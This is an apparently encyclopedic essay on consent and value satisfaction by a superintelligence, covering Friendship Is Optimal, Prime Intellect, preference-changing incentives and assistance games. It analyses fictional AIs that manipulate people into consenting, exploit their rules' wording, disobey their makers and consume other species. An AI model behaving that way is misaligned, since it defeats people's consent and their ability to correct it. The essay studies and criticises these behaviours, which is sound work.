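# Satisfying human values by consent: what a superintelligence could do for people, in fiction and philosophy

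## Three ways to satisfy a person's values

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including persuasion. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, AI researchers and novelists have asked what such a system should do if its purpose were to satisfy human values. The question belongs partly to AI alignment, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the technical project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. It also belongs to the philosophy of well-being, which studies what makes a life good for the person living it, and to the ethics of consent.

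Suppose a retired man wants the railway through his village, which shut when he was a boy, to run again. A system able to do almost anything for him could change the world to give him what he wants, by raising the money, persuading the council and re-laying the track. It could instead change what he wants, so that he comes to like the bus and stops thinking about trains. Or it could ask him first, and change what he wants only if he agrees. Asking determines what the system may do, but the system would still have to change either the railway or the man's wants afterwards.

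Changing what a person wants is not necessarily sinister. Teachers, friends and advertisers do it all the time, and a man who is content to take the bus is in one sense better off than a man who longs for a train he can't have. Most people would still object to waking up with different wants if they had no say in the change.

### The terms

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. A pocket calculator beats everyone only at long division, but a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in drafting a will, reading an X-ray and persuading a reluctant teenager to go back to school.

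A person's values are what she cares about and would defend as worth caring about. A nurse who tells patients the truth when a lie would be easier, and can say why, values honesty. She may also crave a cigarette at the end of her shift, but that want is passing and she might not defend it. A preference is narrower than a value or a want. It is a person's ranking of one option over another at a particular time, such as tea over coffee this morning. When she expresses the ranking in words, commands or ratings, it is a stated preference.

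Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what matters. Two guests might have the same preference not to eat ham, one because of his religion and the other because he dislikes the taste. Making them both like ham would give the second guest a new pleasure, but it would tempt the first to break a rule of his religion.

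Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from what they say and do, in place of programming it in. A music service does a small version of this when it stops playing the songs a listener skips. The common model of the listener, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think too simple, is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that she makes choice c, E[U(c)] is how much she can expect to get out of it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If one song is worth one unit more to her than another, she picks it about 73% of the time at β = 1 and over 99% of the time at β = 5. The system infers U by finding the version that would best explain the choices it observes. But U doesn't record where a want came from. If the service spent a year playing her little except one genre and she grew to like it, that taste counts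 exactly as her older tastes do.

Consent here means agreement that makes an act permissible. A surgeon who opens a patient's knee without her agreement is assaulting her, even if he makes the same cut he would have made with it. Her agreement is valid only if she is competent, informed and free to refuse. These conditions become harder to meet when the one asking for consent is far more capable than the person being asked.

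### A want that comes true and a person who feels satisfied

"Satisfaction" can mean that what a person wanted has happened or that she feels satisfied, and either can occur without the other. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) surveys the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the standard forms of that view, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, whatever the person feels. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) makes the same point about desire theories.

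The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You meet a stranger who has what looks like a fatal disease, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but you never meet again or hear of it. Your desire was fulfilled, but Parfit thought it implausible that this made your life go better. Heathwood discusses one fix, which is to count only the fulfilled desires a person is aware of. This has the awkward implication that a husband's affair does his wife no harm as long as she never finds out and it affects nothing else she cares about.

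Conversely, if someone shows the retired man a convincing film of trains pulling into his village, he may be delighted even though there are still no trains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that everyday talk of happiness often refers to a feeling of contentment like his, while philosophers usually ask how well a person's life is going for that person. An AI system scored only on the man's contentment could show him the film and do nothing about the trains.

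Changing what a person wants involves no deception. Once the man wants the bus and it comes, his want really is satisfied. This makes the method harder to fault than deception, because an objection to it can't rest on a false belief. Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he would give you an ample supply, so you would get what you wanted every morning. He believed few people would accept, but a theory that scores a life by adding up fulfilled desires implies that they should.

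### What a yes is worth to a maximiser

Suppose a satisfied want, meaning one that comes true, scores 10. Relaying the railway subtracts 8, for a net score of 2. Getting the man to prefer the bus subtracts 1, for a net score of 9. A system that maximises the net score would change what he wants, even without any ill will towards him, because the score ignores where wants come from.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, get a similar result from a formal model in which the AI's actions can change how a person scores what happens to him. In their example, Bob at first scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores more of it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so over any run longer than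 two steps, its best policy is to keep influencing him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from clicks implicitly maximize this kind of total, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Their argument is about incentives, and how far a given system acts on them is an empirical question.

Now suppose the system may not change anyone's wants without their consent, and must change the world instead if they refuse. If 5% of people in the man's position would agree unprompted, the expected net is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.35. If a persuasion campaign would raise agreement to 95% but subtract 2 from the net, the expected net becomes 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 2 − 2 = 6.65, so the system campaigns.

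| What the system does | Share of people whose want changes | Expected net |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the world | 0% | 2 |
| Changes the want without asking | 100% | 9 |
| Asks, and accepts the answer | 5% | 2.35 |
| Campaigns, then asks | 95% | 6.65 |

Each extra yes saves the system 7, the difference between 9 and 2. If the campaign gets 90 more people in every hundred to say yes, it saves an average of 6.3 per person and is worthwhile at any cost below that. At a cost of 2, it would be worthwhile even if it raised agreement to only about 34%. If changing the want cost 7 instead of 1, the campaign would cost more than it saved, and the system would simply ask. A consent rule therefore produces a campaign only when a yes saves the system more than the yes costs to obtain.

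The calculation leaves out whether a persuaded yes is worth anything. It enters the same 9 for a man who thought the matter over for a month and for a man who gave in on the fortieth phone call. To discount persuaded agreement, let a want satisfied after a persuaded yes count v, and keep 10 for the 5% who would have agreed anyway. The campaign then yields 0.9v − 2.35, which beats plain asking only if v is above about 5.2. If the designer thought persuaded agreement was worth half as much as free agreement, the system would ask and accept the answer, but at 60% it would campaign.

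The value of v has to come from a view about consent, not from what the man wants. It probably also depends on the particular campaign, because honestly telling him how often the bus runs is persuasion too, and it would leave his yes better informed than an unprompted one.

### Why the question concerns a superintelligence

The choice between changing a person's surroundings and changing the person hardly arises with ordinary advisers. A friend can't rebuild a railway or remake someone's tastes, so the friend listens and perhaps helps write a letter to the council. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. If he is right, a system much more intelligent than people could gain correspondingly greater power over their surroundings and over the people themselves. Both kinds of change would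 become practical, and it would start to matter which took fewer resources.

Some evidence on persuasion comes from AI systems that are not superintelligent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one, British participants rated a policy stance from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Across the attitude experiments, 48% of people who began opposed to a stance supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In another experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence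 out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI systems won with longer replies, about 294 words to the debaters' 54, and made far more checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. A person can therefore leave such a conversation feeling well informed when they are not, which is a poor basis for informed consent.

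These are text chats between strangers, with paid volunteers, about public policy. Nobody asked the participants to let a machine alter what they want, and people may well guard their wants more closely than their views on policy. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later.

That fading would be reassuring if the system had to keep the man persuaded for years, but less so if it needs him to agree only once and acts that same afternoon.

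Undoing the act may then be impossible, sometimes for physical reasons. In the 2012 novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, a superintelligence named CelestAI may copy people's minds into a computer only if they agree, and the copying destroys the brain. But a change in what someone wants can be hard to reverse even when the technology allows it, because the person no longer wants it reversed. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than endless encouragement. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The earlier Alice would have found this horrifying, but the later Alice has no complaint, so she sees no reason to correct it as she would an ordinary mistake.

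### What stories can and cannot do here

Much of the thinking about these choices appears in fiction, for the same reason that Parfit invented his stranger and his drug. A single coherent case, even an unlikely one, can show that a general rule such as "never change anyone's wants without consent" permits something its supporters would reject. The case has to follow the rule, and readers have to be able to see what is wrong with the result. A novella with characters and consequences may make that easier to see than a paragraph does.

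The discussion forum LessWrong uses the term *generalization from fictional evidence* for the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* explains that even a careful author's story is a poor basis for forecasting, because it has to follow one line of events in full detail, and the author cannot write "I don't know" or attach a probability to each turn of the plot. Yudkowsky also objects that someone who begins by asking whether the future will resemble a certain film has skipped the work of deciding which possibilities deserve attention.

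Iceman, who wrote the novella *Friendship Is Optimal* under that pseudonym, made a similar point in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), writing that no existing AI system looked like CelestAI and that none had a utility function, a single score to maximise, in the sense the story assumes. The railway example also assumes a utility function, so its arithmetic is a guide to real systems only to the extent that they behave as if they maximise a single score.

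## The AI in Friendship Is Optimal, which may act only with consent

*Friendship Is Optimal* is a novella of about 40,000 words, set in the world of the children's cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. Iceman published it online in late 2012 and announced it on LessWrong as a story about an optimizer. The optimizer is CelestAI, an AI that may act only with consent and keeps to the wording of that rule throughout. By the end, nearly everyone has agreed to enter its computer, no humans are left outside, and CelestAI is turning one galaxy after another into more computer.

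### The goal and the restrictions

TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, describes the plot and the rules in detail. The toy company Hasbro wants an online game for its new adult fans and hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make it. Hanna, who runs the studio and is one of the world's leading AI experts, builds an artificial version of Princess Celestia, a character from the cartoon, to operate the game. She gives it one drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

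Hanna is in a hurry because she fears that somebody else will soon build something worse than Loki, the AI she made for an earlier game, which had shown signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio switched it off. Her fear proves justified later in the story, when a depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that plans to release a plague to twist every human face into something like a smile. CelestAI destroys that AI before it can do so. A fixed smile is an even worse substitute for satisfied values than a feeling of contentment, so CelestAI's goal is good compared with those of its rivals. According to TV Tropes, it is unclear how much Hanna foresaw. She seems not to grasp what a fully autonomous AI will do, but there are hints that she mostly knew and preferred CelestAI to whatever might have won instead.

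She also adds restrictions. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI needs a person's consent to upload them and may not coerce them into giving it. To alter an uploaded person's mind, it needs verbal or written consent, and the person must want the change "at their fundamental level". It has duties only to beings that fit its program's definition of "human". Readers' comments on *Fandom Classics Part 25* (2013), a review on a blog about pony fiction, add that CelestAI cannot lie to Lars, who works at Hofvarpnir, when he questions it.

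CelestAI's goal is to satisfy people's values without limit, and it may do anything its restrictions don't forbid. It can satisfy people far better once they are inside the computer, because there it has complete knowledge of their minds and controls everything around them. It even awards points, called bits, for satisfying experiences. One character compares his totals and wonders whether an epiphany has really made him four times as happy as a particularly good round of sex. Every upload therefore advances CelestAI's goal a great deal, so CelestAI gains from each extra yes, as the system in the railway example did.

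### How CelestAI gets people to agree

CelestAI first learns people's values on a large scale through a game. According to TV Tropes, it plays every character that a player meets, though many players don't know this, and it improvises the dialogue. A player who stands up for a bullied pony sees his kindness score rise by two. Nobody explains what the points mean, but people like to see a score rise, and CelestAI uses the scores and badges to steer them. It also asks players directly what they think of the game.

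CelestAI then uses what it has learned to persuade players one at a time. It rarely lies outright, because people who caught it would stop trusting it, so it relies on careful wording and on leaving things out. Iceman thought he had undersold this persuasion. Commenting on a sequel by the fan-fiction writer Chatoyance, he agreed it was fair to criticize his CelestAI for sounding much the same with everyone, when it would speak differently to different people.

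After that, CelestAI works on people's circumstances. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill and have little to lose. CelestAI negotiates a deal that lets it offer uploading commercially, and Lars, who thinks the terms are terrible, accepts them for the money and the credit. Walk-in centres open. As more people leave, including those who did essential but unsatisfying jobs, life outside gets worse, and Lars's fortune buys less and less. By this stage, according to TV Tropes's list of the story's frightening elements, CelestAI is gaining enough influence over the world to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload, however reluctant they were at first.

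A person deciding whether to upload compares life inside the simulation with life outside. CelestAI can win consent by improving life inside or by letting life outside get worse, and the consent counts the same either way. It doesn't have to act against anyone in particular to make life outside worse, because each person who leaves makes staying slightly worse for the rest. Early agreements therefore help lead to later ones. A woman who would have refused while her town still had a doctor and a baker may well agree once both have uploaded.

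### David and the pony who needed help

David is a lonely student with no luck in dating. In the game, as TV Tropes tells it, he meets Butterscotch, a shy unicorn whom another pony is harassing. He suggests she block the bully, and they become friends, then a couple. When CelestAI later tries to persuade him to upload, it tells him that most of the attractive women at college are chasing a minority of "alpha bad boys", and that people have lied to him all his life about girls wanting a nice, sweet guy. The story leaves open whether any of this is true, but the argument persuades David, who uploads and becomes a pony named Light Sparks.

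One reader who commented on *Fandom Classics Part 25* had groaned at the dating speech, taking it for the author's own opinion, and was relieved to realise that CelestAI was telling David, an immature student, what was most likely to make him agree. That reading seems right, and it shows what is wrong with David's consent. His consent satisfies Hanna's rule because he wants to upload and says so. But the rule takes no account of how CelestAI influenced his answer. CelestAI was playing both Butterscotch and the bully, and it supplied the theory of dating that made his life outside look hopeless. Suppose a landlord hired an actress to befriend David and an actor to pester her, and David then rented the flat next door to hers. Nobody forced him to sign the lease, but few people would say he had chosen the flat freely.

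David can't check much after he uploads either. CelestAI then gives Butterscotch a mind of her own and removes the constant bullying from her past. Another commenter on the review worked through the physics that CelestAI shows Light Sparks inside the game world and concluded that it is inconsistent. The commenter argued that this fits the story, because a lie would serve Light Sparks's purposes just as well as the truth, but that it means no one living there can trust their own research.

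### Lars, who saw it coming

Lars is a harder case for CelestAI. He cares about money and status, finds the ponies girly, and distrusts the whole business. According to TV Tropes, he accuses CelestAI of coercing people by manipulating events until they upload. CelestAI answers that this isn't coercion by the definition in its program. Under that definition, the choices people make in a situation CelestAI has arranged still count as their own.

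Lars has a point, but it doesn't help him. The restriction relies on the program's definition of "coercion," which evidently covers little beyond direct pressure. CelestAI is required not to lie to him, and it tells him this truthfully, but the restriction still doesn't protect him.

He gives in at one of the walk-in centres, where he drinks a single virtual beer, becomes very drunk and agrees to upload. TV Tropes' contributors take the story to suggest that CelestAI put a large dose of alcohol into his bloodstream. Most legal and ethical systems would reject an agreement made in that state, but the program requires only that a person say the right words, whether or not he is sober or understands what will follow.

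The same loose consent rule occasionally helps someone. Rachel, a young girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to a centre and becomes a pegasus called Almond Tart. If the rule had required a competent adult's consent, the centre would have turned her away and perhaps sent her back to her mother. Anyone who wants to tighten the rule because of Lars also has to decide how it should apply to Rachel.

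Lars's second agreement is to a change in his brain. He spends a miserable first month as a pony called Hoppy Times because he doesn't enjoy being a pony. He then learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain to make him enjoy it, but that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and he realises that it has done exactly that. He asks for the change, and CelestAI makes it.

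This agreement passes a stricter test than the first. Lars knows what the change will do, asks for it in words, and by now really wants it. Even the month of misery had some value, since it taught him more about what life as an unaltered pony was like for him than any description could have. But he had no body to go back to, so he could only stay miserable or be altered. A surgeon could get a patient's signature for a second operation in the same way, by keeping her in pain for a month until she signed. CelestAI had made refusal unbearable, and that is a problem regardless of which changes to a mind are acceptable.

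Lars may not be unusual. One commenter on *Fandom Classics Part 25* suspected that plenty of people would be unhappy in the game world, but that it wouldn't matter because CelestAI could persuade them, even by lying, to permit whatever alteration would make them happy. On this reading, the two consent rules together favour CelestAI, because once a person has agreed to enter the game world, CelestAI can easily get their consent to be altered.

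CelestAI makes some changes to a person's mind when it copies it. TV Tropes lists control of a four-legged body, a pony's social gestures and a tendency to find ponies attractive. CelestAI accepts consent to upload even from someone who is drunk, but it is stricter about requests to die. It lets some uploaded people die if they ask, but only when it is also convinced that death would satisfy their values.

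### The last man, and those who were never asked

One man, the last human on Earth, never agrees to be uploaded. According to TV Tropes' summary, he is about the only person CelestAI fails to persuade. It doesn't upload him against his will, though it would score higher if it did. Soon after he dies, CelestAI begins to consume the planet.

His case shows that the restriction does constrain the AI. A superintelligence with every means of overriding one old rule leaves him alone for the rest of his life. But the rule gives him a veto only over his own brain, so he could refuse to become a pony but couldn't stop others from agreeing to. Everyone he might have talked to, and the whole society he might have wanted to live in, disappeared because other people consented.

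The animals and plants around him had no veto. CelestAI treats anything outside its definition of "human" as raw material, so it kills all the remaining life on Earth as it turns the planet into a computer. It then does the same to the Milky Way and later to other galaxies, including some with intelligent life.

In one distant galaxy, CelestAI finds a species with six limbs. Most people wouldn't call these creatures human, but they fit the program's definition, which seems to depend on the structure of the brain, so CelestAI tries to persuade them to upload. The consent rule doesn't cover intelligent species that fail the definition, and CelestAI destroys them for their matter without asking. Hanna wrote the definition before anybody knew that any of these species existed, and she had not considered what it would mean for those it excluded.

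The consent rule does seem to apply to some beings that CelestAI has made. Iceman has said that CelestAI gives the ponies it creates as companions the same value as humans, which raises a separate question about creating people designed to be willing.

### Two sequels

Iceman allowed other writers to set stories in the same world, and many did. Two of these stories change the conditions under which people consent.

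*Caelum Est Conterrens*, by Chatoyance, follows Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game and has to work out what permanent emigration would mean. According to its description, the story is about whether she can hope to understand this and whether she can trust CelestAI. Síofra wants to know what she would be agreeing to, so she is closer than David or Lars to the person a consent rule is supposed to protect. One early reader said the story fills a hole in the original, which never showed how an ordinary player becomes involved enough to consider leaving. In the opening chapters, small things draw Síofra in. The game pronounces her unusual name correctly without having heard it, and CelestAI tells her to go to bed. Some readers found this charming and others found it sinister.

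Her question is difficult even if CelestAI tells her only the truth. A commenter on *Fandom Classics Part 25* complained that the original novella dismisses the worry that the person who walks into the centre dies and a copy wakes up in the game. If that worry is right, someone who agrees to upload to live longer has misunderstood what they are agreeing to. Philosophers disagree about whether the person survives, so it is hard to see what people could honestly be told before they consent.

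*Always Say No*, by Defoloce, is set later, after most people have uploaded and civilisation has all but collapsed. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI enlists Greg, a former American soldier, to help it reach people who are now willing to upload. They need little persuading, but they are choosing between the game and a world ruined by the earlier uploads, so their willingness is weak evidence of what they would have chosen before the collapse.

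### Why some readers see a utopia

In *MLP*, an essay about the cartoon and its fans, Gwern reports that the novella split its readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction, he writes, is that life in it "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". Nobody seems to have surveyed readers, so the even split is one well-read fan's impression, but other accounts agree that many readers saw a utopia. The reviewer in *Fandom Classics Part 25* called the story probably the most disturbing fan fiction he had read, in large part because so many of the commenters weren't disturbed. According to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told that the story was cosmic horror rather than wish fulfillment.

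One camp may be judging how life goes for uploaded people, while the other may be judging how Lars came to be uploaded and what happened to the species that didn't count. Uploaded people do not age or fall ill, and if they "die" in the game they wake up in hospital. After hundreds of millions of years most of them show no sign of boredom, partly because CelestAI can remove the feeling if they ask. There is a lot to like in these lives, although whether satisfied values are enough for a good life is open to dispute.

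Iceman tells the story in a way that leaves room for both. The reviewer praised its neutral tone and pointed out that readers learn CelestAI's reasoning through characters who often understand only part of it. Many of those characters end up content, but this is weak evidence for the same reason that applied to Alice and her diet. CelestAI has persuaded all of them and altered some, so they are the people least likely to object.

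How readers judge the ending also depends on what they compare it with. Gwern's typical reader compared it with the present. A post also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on the discussion forum for the science-fiction setting Eldraeverse, compares it with what usually happens in that setting when amateurs build a god, and concludes that humanity was "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" to survive in recognisable form. The post adds that the Eldraeverse's own ruling machine would happily satisfy people with ponies if ponies suited them, under "rather tighter consent rules". That would remove two of Hanna's choices, the requirement that everyone's happiness involve ponies and the loose test for consent.

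Another reader, commenting on the review, thought society accepted uploading far too quickly, given that "step one is to toss your brain into a blender", and found the human characters thin. This is a fair criticism of how the novella portrays people. It matters less for the argument about consent, which depends only on the claim that if a system could persuade nearly anyone, a rule requiring only that people say yes would hardly restrict it.

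### Iceman disowns the forecast

Iceman wrote the novella partly to draw attention to AI safety. In November 2023, with chatbots in wide use, he posted *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, in which he rejected the story as a guide to the future. He traced its assumptions to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and others reasoned mathematically about ideal agents. Iceman wrote that this starting point leads to "a cinematic universe" of formal utility functions, formal game theory and minds that simulate one another to predict each other's moves.

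His claim that no existing system had such a utility function covered AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and the language model GPT. He didn't count even AutoGPT, which has a language model set itself tasks and carry them out, as an agent in MIRI's sense. Nobody was giving an AI a goal like CelestAI's and seeing it extend the goal in ways its makers would reject and conclude that it should improve itself. He was describing the systems of 2023, and his complaint was more about how they worked than how capable they were.

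The essay *varieties of doom* also attributes to him the point that language models learn human values from text, and it calls the retraction "premature". It is critical of the novella's influence, describing the book as nominally a horror story whose main effect has been to make readers long for pony heaven.

The essay's other arguments partly support Iceman. The essay holds that progress towards human-level AI has depended mostly on computing power and much less on brilliant design, which makes it less likely that one small team will build a mind that leaves everyone else behind. CelestAI's success depends on such a lead, since it deletes Hanna's research from the internet and persuades rival programmers to upload before they can build a competitor. But the essay also expects that machines may come to fill people's social and emotional roles so well that no human desire is better satisfied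 by another human. Butterscotch fills such a role in the story, and a machine could do so without a utility function.

Iceman's objection is a good reason not to expect a machine to acquire CelestAI's goal in the way the novella describes, but it does less to defend the consent rule. David and Lars said yes because CelestAI, which gained from their agreement, also controlled the conditions in which they gave it. An agent doesn't need a utility function in MIRI's sense to do this. A timeshare salesman on commission does it when he pours customers wine before bringing out the contract.

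## Doing what people ask for

An AI system whose only goal was to do what people told it would, unlike CelestAI, have no plan of its own to talk them into. But a command expresses only a small part of what the person giving it cares about, and a very capable system could carry out the command while ruining the rest.

### What a wish leaves out

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the problem with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so that outcome tends to happen, within the laws of physics. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't rescue his mother from a burning building himself. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up her photograph for its sensors to identify her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her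 body away from the building, which meets the condition he set.

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and it automatically treats a press of that button as a terrible outcome, whatever the wish. A burning beam kills the owner before he can reach the button. The pump avoids futures in which somebody presses the button, but this doesn't rule out futures in which the owner dies first.

If the son had ruled out explosions, his mother could still have fallen from a window and broken her neck. A human rescuer would need no such instructions. People rarely think to forbid plans they would find appalling, because those plans don't occur to them. The list of things to forbid also has no obvious end, since the son cares whether his mother is burned, whether the rescue terrifies her and whether the family dog dies. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".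 A genie that already shared the son's values would be safe, but it would also save his mother without being asked.

That conclusion is too strong for a device that pushes gently. On the essay's description of the pump, the chance of an outcome o once the pump is running is

P′(o) ∝ P(o) · (1 − r(o))

Here P(o) is the chance of the outcome without the pump, and r(o) is the chance that the pump resets time if the outcome occurs. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters carry the mother 50 metres from the centre, and a 1 in a million chance that an explosion throws her 200 metres. If the chance that the pump doesn't reset time is proportional to distance, the odds of the explosion relative to the rescue are multiplied by only four, and the rescue is still 25,000 times likelier. If that chance rises tenfold with every 25 metres, those odds are multiplied by a million, and the explosion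 becomes ten times likelier than the rescue.

The same incomplete wish is therefore fairly safe when the power granting it is weak, but deadly when that power is strong. A weak power mostly selects among outcomes that might well have happened anyway, which the son's ordinary expectations cover. A superintelligence that maximised distance would search for outcomes that nobody expected.

### Prime Intellect and the three laws

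In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, the machine that grants requests also follows the three laws of robotics invented by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless they order it to harm somebody, and it must preserve itself where the first two laws permit.

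The computer, Prime Intellect, soon disobeys its maker, a programmer named Lawrence, for his own good. After a man fires a rifle at Lawrence in a television studio, Lawrence says he will order the computer to appear on stage with him again. It refuses, because obeying would expose him to another sniper. Lawrence is annoyed but also proud. Under Asimov's ranking, a person gets what he asks for only if the machine judges that it won't hurt him.

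Prime Intellect then discovers how to move and rebuild matter at will, and Lawrence hurriedly tries to add rules about permission. It accepts a rule against altering a human being without permission, and another against interpreting people's minds to predict their behaviour. It rejects a rule against using technology on a person's surroundings without permission, because that would conflict with what the First Law already compels it to do. In a nearby hospital, a nurse has given a 106-year-old woman named Caroline too much morphine, and her heart has stopped. Without being asked, Prime Intellect restarts her heart, removes every molecule of the drug and then removes her tumours. Her pain returns without the morphine, but Prime Intellect doesn't yet know this.

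Most people would want a passer-by to restart their heart without waiting for permission, so a sensible permission rule needs an exception for emergencies. But Prime Intellect decides what counts as an emergency. It then replaces all the radioactive material on Earth with harmless atoms, which disarms every nuclear weapon, because it sees no good reason to keep the weapons. It does this without holding a vote, though many people might have voted for it.

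Six centuries later, Williams shows what happens to people who get nearly everything they ask for. Prime Intellect is not allowed to work out what each of a person's neurons does, but if someone tells it to stimulate a particular neuron, it obeys, because the order describes a physical act. Some people find their pleasure centres this way, have Prime Intellect stimulate them continuously, and never do anything else. They asked for each step, but the rule that protects their minds from prying also stops Prime Intellect from checking whether this is what they wanted.

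A person's requests can also conflict with one another, so a machine that does what people ask needs a rule for choosing between them. Characters called Death Jockeys contract with Prime Intellect to die painfully and be brought back, and some change their minds partway through. Prime Intellect divides the impact of acting, as each law measures it, by the impact of not acting, and it must act if the result is below 1. When a Death Jockey changes her mind, the result drops to about 1.06, just above the threshold, so her earlier order narrowly prevails over the later one.

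The same calculation ends the story. The figure for reversing the Change, the event that put everyone in Prime Intellect's care, starts at 4.6. Caroline argues that everybody will eventually order Prime Intellect to stimulate their pleasure centres, that it will have to obey, and that they will then be as good as dead. The figure falls to 1.12, then to 1.002 when Lawrence says he agrees. He then asks Prime Intellect to stimulate his own pleasure centre, a request it has granted to many others. The figure falls to 0.999, and the world collapses.

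In a later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames Prime Intellect's design, which has no ethical system and takes people's immediate desires as its goals. He suggests that, on one reading of the ending, Prime Intellect has learned that it can't rely entirely on what people think they need. He may be right, but a paternalist would say the same, and Prime Intellect was already acting on that view when it kept Lawrence off the stage.

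### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Unlike the Outcome Pump, which understands nothing, a superintelligence would understand a great deal, so one possible shortcut is to tell it to do what people mean. A system that couldn't understand this instruction wouldn't be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and a more intelligent one would presumably get it right.

The shortcut assumes that a system which knows what people mean will act on it. A con man may understand what a widow wants from her savings better than her bank does, and use that understanding to rob her. CelestAI presumably knows what Lars means by "coercion", but it follows the definition in its program. A superintelligence could predict in detail how much its plans would horrify its makers, but the prediction would affect those plans only if its goals gave weight to their horror. The makers can't leave this problem to the finished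 superintelligence, because they have to give it goals before it exists. If they get the goals slightly wrong, the system will judge any proposed correction by those same wrong goals.

In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky said he had never claimed that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. His claim was about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much the system's own goals would have to include. The distinction matters more now that chatbots interpret everyday requests well. If someone asks a chatbot how to get his mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest causing a gas explosion. This is good evidence that a machine can learn what people mean, but weaker evidence about what it would do under strong pressure to score well on something else.

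### Learning wants from behaviour

If a wish is too short, the system could try to infer the rest from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system learns to behave in ways that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, as the music service did with its listener. The formula the music service used treats people's mistakes as random.

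Many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a woman trying to quit smoking accepts nine of every ten cigarettes her friends offer. At β = 1, the formula implies that accepting a cigarette is worth ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, more to her than refusing one. Watching her for another year would only make the system more confident in that estimate, and it would keep the house stocked with cigarettes.

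Inverse reinforcement learning also treats the person as though she were acting alone, with the machine looking on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into a game for two players, often called an assistance game. The human and the robot share one reward function, which is the human's, but the robot doesn't know at first what it is. In the notation of *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), both players try to maximise

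E[Σ γᵗ · r(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

At each step t, the world is in a state s, the human takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R. The reward r depends on θ, the human's objective, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the example of a person and a robot cooking together when only the person knows the recipe. Suppose she wants either soup or salad, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. Its help is worth 10 if it prepares the right dish and nothing otherwise. Both dishes need tomatoes, which are nearest, so she would start with them if she were cooking alone. If she does the same with the robot, it has to guess the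 dish, and its help is worth 5 on average. If she first goes out of her way to fetch stock, which only the soup needs, the detour reduces the reward by 1, but the robot knows she is making soup and they end up with 9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a person who acts as they would alone is not playing the game in the best way. The robot has reason to ask questions before committing itself and, in some versions of the game, to let people switch it off.

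However, the game assumes that the user knows her own reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) breaks the game into steps, in one of which the user "observes" this function. An efficient solution could then be for her to transmit the whole function to the machine, after which both would maximise it. Real people have no such function to transmit. The retired man knows that he wants his railway back, but he can't say how many units of reward it is worth compared with a warm house or a visit from his daughter.

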